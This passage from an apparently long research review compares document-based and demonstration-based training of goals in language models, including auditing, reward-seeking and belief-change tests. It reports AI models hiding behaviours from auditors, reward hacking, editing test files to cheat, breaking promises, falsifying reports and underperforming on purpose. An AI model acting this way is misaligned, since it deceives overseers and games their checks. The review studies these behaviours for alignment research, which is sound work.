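Training on more documents did not strengthen the boundary. In a separate series of models, risky advice was least common after 300 million tokens of documents, at 26%, and rose to 38% after 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect something like Negation Neglect. Each document shows misconduct and also restricts it to the research mode, and with enough repetition the model may learn the misconduct more strongly than the restriction. Documents on harmless subjects, such as an AI that relates everything to baking in the special mode, also reduced misconduct, though by less, so the documents' content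 does not explain all of the reduction.

### Why the two results do not conflict

| | OpenAI | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About the size of o4-mini | Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion parameters |
| Documents | 340 million tokens of stories about AIs behaving well or badly | 300 million tokens, mostly annotated transcripts of misconduct, plus 300 million of ordinary text |
| Later training | Mathematics, code and reasoning | Ordinary chats, then harmful advice |
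| Link back to the documents | None | The invented word in the system prompt |
| Tests | Multiple-choice, chat and agent tasks | Single replies |

The difference in the fourth row probably matters most. A mathematics problem contains nothing connected to stories about trustworthy AIs, whereas every piece of risky advice came with a word whose meaning the documents had defined. OpenAI tested whether a general disposition would persist and appear in unfamiliar situations. Documents could easily fail to produce such a disposition and still change what a model learned from particular training examples, which is what O'Brien's team tested.

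The persistence that Kutasov and colleagues found fits both results, since their reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of conduct that their documents described. All three projects used documents with many narrated examples, so none shows how durable a description is on its own. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining, but documents added in midtraining and demonstrations added later both come after pretraining, so the effects of either could wear off.

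Researchers could start a direct comparison with AuditBench, whose public models were trained to have the same behaviours by each route. They could give each pair of models the same further training and measure which one lost its behaviour sooner. They would first have to choose pairs in which the behaviour was equally strong, and account for the demonstrations that the document-trained models also received.

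### What a model says it values and what it does

Baines and colleagues compare their clerks, which still endorsed the Charter after switching to profit, with Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers at Anthropic trained in 2026 to seek reward. Hacker-Opus takes destructive actions to obtain reward, but in chat-based tests it appears indistinguishable from the version used for comparison. Baines and colleagues do not report which kinds of training text produced Hacker-Opus, so the case shows that a model's stated objective can differ from the one it acts on, but not whether documents or demonstrations make this more likely.

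The divergence may arise because such a model recognises questions about its values and hides the answers. It may also arise because the conversation offers no reward to pursue, so the objective doesn't affect what the model says. Researchers could test the second explanation by adding a visible score to an otherwise ordinary chat. There is little reason to suspect concealment in Dispatch, because the examples that changed the clerks' choices contained no questions about the Charter, so the clerks got no practice in misdescribing it.

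AuditBench deliberately trains models to deny behaviours that they continue to show. Flattery and self-promotion remained easy to find because they appear in ordinary replies. How often the investigator found other behaviours depended on the test. It found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs by chatting, and in 41 when it could read summaries of longer conversations from an automated auditing program. It found a concern with animal welfare more often by chatting (60 runs) than with the summaries (37).

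A confession is not reliable evidence of an objective either. One tool was meant to make the models more honest by adding a vector to their activations. The models often admitted to misconduct they had not engaged in, which sent the investigator after false leads, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

### Do the two routes leave the same internal state?

The audits provide some evidence that the activations of at least some document-trained models contained more information an investigator could use than those of demonstration-trained models. After supervised concealment training, tools that read or alter a model's activations raised the investigator's success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on demonstration-trained ones. After KTO, the tools did slightly worse than plain chat on both.

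The tools may have detected features that don't drive the behaviour. In the model sceptical of AI laws, one tool found features for AI governance and for criticism of government, but a model that had only read a great deal about regulation might have the same features. The Haiku experiments described earlier tested for a causal role by suppressing the features, which reduced the behaviour. Researchers could compare the two routes in the same way, by identifying the features that drive the behaviour in a document-trained model, suppressing them in its demonstration-trained counterpart, and checking whether the behaviour weakens there too. Until someone does this, similar behaviour is not evidence of a shared mechanism, nor is a difference in how easily auditors find the behaviour evidence of different objectives.

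## When does success on new cases show that a goal was inferred from examples?

A model's success on a new kind of case is evidence that it inferred a goal from examples only if it would have succeeded without a description of the goal. Researchers can check this by training another copy on the examples alone. Even if that copy succeeds, the examples may have strengthened an idea it already had from pretraining instead of teaching it a new goal.

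### Four explanations for one correct choice

Suppose a company wants an AI purchasing assistant that favours local suppliers. Its developers train a model on articles about such an assistant, some of which mention that it hires local lawyers. They then fine-tune the model on chats in which the assistant picks local caterers and stationers over slightly cheaper ones from elsewhere. None of the chats involves lawyers, but when a user asks for a law firm, the fine-tuned model recommends a local one.

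One possible explanation is *induction*, in which the model inferred from the caterer and stationer examples that the assistant prefers local suppliers, then applied this to lawyers. Another is *recall*, in which the model learned from the articles that the assistant hires local lawyers, and the chats contributed little more than the format of the answer.

*Selection* needs both the articles and the chats. If the articles describe several assistants, such as one that buys locally and one that minimises cost, the model may learn from the chats which one it is supposed to be. It uses abduction to infer the described assistant from the chats, then deduction to work out from the description what to do about the law firm.

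In *activation*, the chats make the model rely more on an idea it already had from pretraining. Many people have written in favour of buying locally, so the chats may only need to make the model favour it more. Similarly, a shift towards risk seems to explain much of what models learn from examples of gambling.

These explanations predict different results when researchers change the training. The table shows whether the model should still favour the local law firm.

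| Explanation | No chats | No articles | Articles never mention lawyers | No articles, and an invented quality instead of "local" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, given enough examples |
| Recall | Yes | No | No | No |
| Selection | Only by chance | No | Yes, if they state the general policy | No |
| Activation | No | Yes | Yes | No |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. It might recall the answer for lawyers and use induction for plumbers.

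Induction and activation are the hardest to tell apart. By Bayes' rule, examples can raise a goal's probability only if it was above zero to begin with. In selection the candidate goals come from the articles, and in activation they come from pretraining. In induction the model builds the goal from simpler ideas, so it differs from activation in degree. Success is therefore better evidence of induction when the goal is a set of five random preference weights, like those GPT-4o learned from thousands of choices, than when it is a single familiar idea such as "buy local".

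### The four-condition test

To separate the effects of the articles and the chats, researchers need four versions of the model: one trained on neither, one on descriptions only, one on demonstrations only, and one on both. Let $Y$ be the share of held-out questions on which a version makes the choice that fits the goal. The *interaction*, which Baines and colleagues calculated for the cream cheese experiment, is

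$$\begin{aligned} I &= Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{descriptions}} - Y_{\text{demonstrations}} + Y_{\text{neither}} \\ &= (Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{descriptions}}) - (Y_{\text{demonstrations}} - Y_{\text{neither}}). \end{aligned}$$

It is the benefit of the demonstrations to a model that has read the descriptions, minus their benefit to a model that has not.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They give the percentage of questions about law firms on which each version of the purchasing assistant recommends the local firm.

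| | No chats | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| No articles | 20 | 45 |
| Articles | 30 | 85 |

The interaction is $85 - 30 - 45 + 20 = 30$ percentage points. The chats raise the rate by 25 points in a model that has not read the articles and by 55 points in one that has.

Only the rise from 20% to 45% shows what the model can learn from the chats without the articles, so that comparison, not the interaction, tests whether examples are enough.

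An interaction of zero would not show induction either. Suppose the version with only articles scored 75% and the version with only chats scored 30%, while the version with neither stayed at 20% and the version with both at 85%. Then $I = 85 - 75 - 30 + 20 = 0$. The two effects would add up, and most of the success would come from reading the articles.

### What a positive interaction leaves open

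Selection would explain the 30 points in the invented example, because the chats would determine which of the described assistants the model acts as. But other processes could produce the same number. The chats may have taught the model to answer in the format that the researchers score, so that its score reflected what it had already learned. Or the articles may have made the model more sensitive to where suppliers are based, which would make the pattern in the chats easier to find by induction.

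Researchers could test the format explanation by teaching the articles-only version to answer questions in which every supplier is local. They could test the attention explanation with articles that discuss suppliers' locations at length but never describe an assistant's preference. If those articles raised the score as much as the originals did, the model would not have needed a description of the goal.

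A real experiment has the same ambiguity. *Shallow Beliefs* used documents that presented reward hacking as helpful for alignment, then taught the model to hack through reinforcement learning. The table gives the average misalignment scores, excluding the scenario about sabotaging a monitoring system.

| | Before learning to hack | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
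| Documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The interaction is $0.432 - 0.298 - 0.298 + 0.265 = 0.101$. The researchers wrote the documents to prevent misalignment, so this is the opposite of what they wanted. The four scores cannot show whether the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misconduct, as the researchers prefer to explain it, or left the model more fragile under any further training. The researchers have some evidence against fragility. When they trained the document-trained model on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, it scored only 0.334, so most of the rise to 0.432 depended on learning to hack. However, both scores from before reinforcement learning come from single models, so nobody knows how much they would vary if the team repeated the document training.

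### Ceilings and unequal doses

In the monitoring scenario, a ceiling can hide an interaction between the documents and learning to hack. The documents alone raised the misconduct rate from almost 0 to about 0.9, so learning to hack could add at most about 0.1. Including this scenario in the average makes the combined effect of documents and hacking look smaller relative to the starting point.

Suppose the version with neither kind of training scores 20%, each kind alone brings it to 70%, and both together bring it to 95%. Then $I = 95 - 70 - 70 + 20 = -25$ points. Each kind alone adds 50 points, so $I$ could be zero only if both together scored 120%, which is impossible. The negative value therefore doesn't show that the two routes interfere with each other.

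Log-odds reduce this problem, because a change near 95% counts for more than the same change near 50%. With $\operatorname{logit}(Y) = \ln\frac{Y}{1-Y}$, the calculation becomes

$$2.944 - 0.847 - 0.847 - 1.386 = -0.136,$$

which is close to zero. The interference was mostly an effect of the scale. By contrast, the 30-point interaction for the purchasing assistant is still clearly positive in log-odds, at about 1.4, and the 36-point interaction in Dispatch becomes about 1.8. A claim that two routes strengthen each other is more convincing when it holds on both scales.

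Unequal amounts of training can also create an interaction. The version trained on both kinds of text usually gets more training than the others. Learning often starts slowly and then speeds up, so doubling the training on the same material can more than double its effect. If the articles contain worked examples, they may simply be acting as extra demonstrations. Researchers could check this by giving the demonstrations-only version twice as many chats. They could also replace whatever text each version lacks with an equal amount of unrelated text.

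Counting tokens is not always enough to compare how much practice two models had. The document-trained model in *Shallow Beliefs* began to hack earlier than the original Llama did, which might have given it more practice. The researchers argue that it did not, because their training method compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem. Once every answer is a successful hack, the rewards are equal and the updates almost vanish, so each run gets about the same amount of effective practice no matter when it starts to hack. The model's misalignment also stayed level after that point, as expected if further training had little effect.

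The team also reduced the share of synthetic documents from 50% of the training text to 10% and then 1%, adding ordinary text to keep the total from falling. The model's misalignment before reinforcement learning did not decrease, so the problem was probably not that the model had read too many of these documents.

### Controls for each explanation

Fictional concepts like those Baines and colleagues used in Dispatch make activation less likely but don't rule it out, because fairness and thrift are familiar ideas even in an invented harbour. Researchers therefore still need the version trained on neither kind of text.

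To rule out recall, researchers can test cases that are missing from both the documents and the demonstrations but whose correct answer still follows from the goal. The Charter is a list of separate conventions, so nobody could work out its tie-break for deferrals from its other clauses. A model's failure to do so is weak evidence that models cannot infer goals. The goal of buying locally, however, also applies to purchases that nobody has mentioned. Researchers could keep plumbers out of both the articles and the chats, then ask the model to hire one. They would need to search the finished articles for plumbers, since the language model that wrote the articles might have added one unasked.

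The Dispatch control models were given unrelated documents with a matching number of tokens, which rules out the amount of text as an explanation. But thousands of articles about AI assistants might change how a model represents its role, whatever preferences the articles describe. A closer control would use articles in the same style about another company's assistant that has no preference about location.

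Dispatch reversed the descriptions while keeping the ambiguous demonstrations identical. This can show that the descriptions made a difference, but it cannot show induction, meaning that the model inferred the goal from the examples. A test of induction needs examples that favour one goal and articles that describe another. If the model follows the examples, it has learned something from them that it did not get from the articles. The Dispatch clerks that switched to profit after a few conflicting examples pass this test, but saving money is such a familiar aim that activation explains their behaviour at least as well as induction.

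### Has the training damaged the model?

Training can change a model in ways unrelated to its goals. A model damaged by training might fail to choose the local law firm because it can no longer follow the question. It might also choose the local firm only because it always picks the first firm on the list.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (June 2026) describes checks for such damage. The team tested AuditBench models, emergent misalignment models and models trained to play particular characters. They measured general knowledge, the ability to follow precise instructions, needless refusals and how well the models predicted ordinary web text. They also scored the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1.

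Most of the models kept their general knowledge but became worse at following instructions. Almost all had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Incoherent preferences make it harder to attribute any goal to a model.

The same tests produced evidence of recall. The team collected 18,584 responses from the smaller AuditBench models trained on documents about the fictional PRISM-4, without telling the models to play PRISM-4. The responses mentioned PRISM-4 or its maker 15.2% of the time. In a sample of 300 responses with such a mention, 41% answered prompts unrelated to AI or technology, and about half of those presented the model's hidden behaviour as a documented fact. A model that repeats its documents this readily may also be repeating them on a held-out case.

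Commenters on the post disputed how serious the damage is. One argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat-tuned model, and that a model trained to be poetic will follow precise instructions less well. Another, who had worked on AuditBench, pointed out that his team trained these smaller models in a format without reasoning, which probably explains why some produced garbled reasoning. These objections weaken the claim that the models are broken. But a four-condition test compares models with one another, so researchers still need to know whether the version trained on both kinds of text is more degraded than the others.

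### Changing a belief to reveal an objective

The four-condition test shows which training text led to a behaviour. Another kind of test looks for an objective that a model already has, whatever its source. If a waiter hurries after hearing that the restaurant now pays bonuses for speed, he probably cares about the bonus. Researchers can similarly use SDF to change a language model's belief about the world, choosing a belief that should affect its choices only if it has a particular goal. The documents are not meant to give the model that goal.

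*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used this method to study *reward-seeking*, defined as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that pursues high scores and a model that serves its users behave identically.

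An early version of the test, which changed only one belief, failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. It then read documents about a fictional EU law requiring *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building lists in Python, instead of loops. It concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, so it used comprehensions. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. The waiter might likewise hurry because he assumes the guests want faster service. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, adds that documents about comprehensions might also just make a model more likely to think of them.

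The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of a model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy reads the reverse. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the rate at which a copy uses feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

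It is positive when the grader influences the model more than the other party does, negative when the other party influences the model more, and near zero when both influence the model equally or neither does.

Each copy trained on 9,200 documents, half about each party, with the amount of text balanced between them. The documents describe the parties' preferences but never show a model acting on them, because the copy might imitate that behaviour. The team kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may recognise them as a test. When GPT-5.5 saw conflicting preferences in its prompt, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

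To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the model did side with users more than the original model had. Their explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, so the validation is less clean than if the test had succeeded for all three models.

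### What belief changes revealed

The team then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader gap grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at learning from documents, the other gaps should have grown too.

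A further experiment tested honesty. Documents now described a grader that rewards completing tasks at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
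|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages. Højmark and colleagues also use log-odds for their coding results, after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't produce an infinite value.

Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. A researcher who tested only one set would have mistaken this for an effect of the belief about the grader. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on that belief, and the same pattern appeared when the model had to choose whether to falsify a regulatory report. But the honesty documents describe situations similar to the promise test, so recall could contribute to the result, which was not possible for coding style.

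The method also gives evidence about what models learn from practice. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and that version learned to cheat by editing the files that tested its code. On choices between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version that cheated. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

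This comparison has the same structure as the four-condition test. Models that had practised cheating and models that had not read documents in which the grader preferred either comprehensions or loops. The change in the gap, $86 - 33 = 53$ points, is an interaction between practice and belief. Unit tests check whether code works, not how it builds a list, so practice apparently made the model more responsive to a grader preference that training had not rewarded.

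This is good evidence that the effects of rewarded practice can spread beyond the practised behaviour without documents that describe the goal. It is not clear evidence that the model inferred the goal from examples, because the original model already sided with the grader to some extent and had probably learned about graders and rewards in pretraining. Practice may have activated an idea it already had.

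### Limits of belief-change tests

A small gap is hard to interpret because the model may not care about the grader, or may not have thought of the documents while writing code. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), by members of the same team, reports that models often failed to bring up an implanted fact during a task even though they could state it when asked. The size of a gap also depends on how believable the documents are about each party. Changes in the gap between checkpoints are more reliable than its absolute size, since every checkpoint read the same documents. But the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

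The documents may also change something other than the intended belief. Apollo Research describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that it would have knowledge removed if it scored too well on a benchmark, to see whether it would underperform on purpose to protect itself. It sometimes underperformed on purpose, but because it believed the knowledge had already been removed and it could no longer do well. From the score alone, the team could have wrongly concluded that it was protecting itself.

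The team proposes looking for such side effects by giving the original and retrained models many varied prompts, then having a language model judge whether the implanted belief explains every difference between their answers. Any difference the belief cannot explain is a possible side effect. Højmark and colleagues did not run this comparison.

Even a reliable grader gap does not show why a model wants to please its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim. To distinguish these motives, Apollo Research suggests changing a different belief, about whether graders can affect the model's ability to achieve its long-term goals. A model that seeks approval only as a means should care less about pleasing graders it believes cannot affect those goals.

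Baines and colleagues cite one other paper that uses implanted knowledge to distinguish motives that otherwise lead to the same behaviour, *Building comparative motivation profiles with instrumental interventions* by Vella Zarb and colleagues (2026).

A similar test would work for the purchasing assistant. Researchers could train one copy on news stories about a law firm that has moved its only office into town, and a second copy on stories in which a rival firm has moved there instead. The stories would not mention the assistant or anyone's preference for local firms. If each copy recommended the firm that its stories placed in town, it would be using a new fact to serve an aim it already had, rather than recalling a description of that choice. Repeating the test on versions trained with and without the original articles would show whether the chats alone could produce that aim.

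### Does it matter where a goal came from?

One reply to these concerns is that real training always mixes descriptions with demonstrations. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on documents about its constitution as well as on chats. This reply is adequate if a developer only wants to know whether the combination works, such as whether it reduces blackmail, but it doesn't support the claim that the chats alone would have done so. A developer who leaves out the documents to save money, or who faces a situation that no document covers, has to know what the documents and chats each contribute.

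A model can have a real goal regardless of how it acquired it, at least if a goal is whatever explains the model's choices across many situations. Someone who gives up meat after reading a book is as much a vegetarian as someone who does so after visiting farms. Model organisms trained on documents can therefore help researchers study what a model does with a goal, or practise finding one, but they are less useful for showing how goals arise. Auditing tools that work on them may also fail on a model that learned the same goal through rewards and has no documents about it to repeat.

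This reply still requires evidence that the model has a goal. A model that remembers separate sentences about caterers, stationers and lawyers could pass every test on those three without having a general preference for local suppliers. Its choice of plumber, or its response to news that a firm has moved, would be better evidence.

The third reply is that no pretrained language model learns from examples alone, because it has already read about almost every goal that people pursue. This is true, so it is very hard to show that examples alone created a goal in such a model. The CoinRun agents come closer, since they learned to go right without having read anything. But demonstrations could still be enough to give an ordinary pretrained model a goal without documents written for that purpose. Comparing the version trained only on demonstrations with the version trained on neither demonstrations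 nor such documents tests this more modest claim.

General knowledge from pretraining is also very different from a description of the test case. A model that knows what "local" means still has to work out what the chosen caterers and stationers have in common, but it doesn't need to if it has read that the assistant hires local lawyers.
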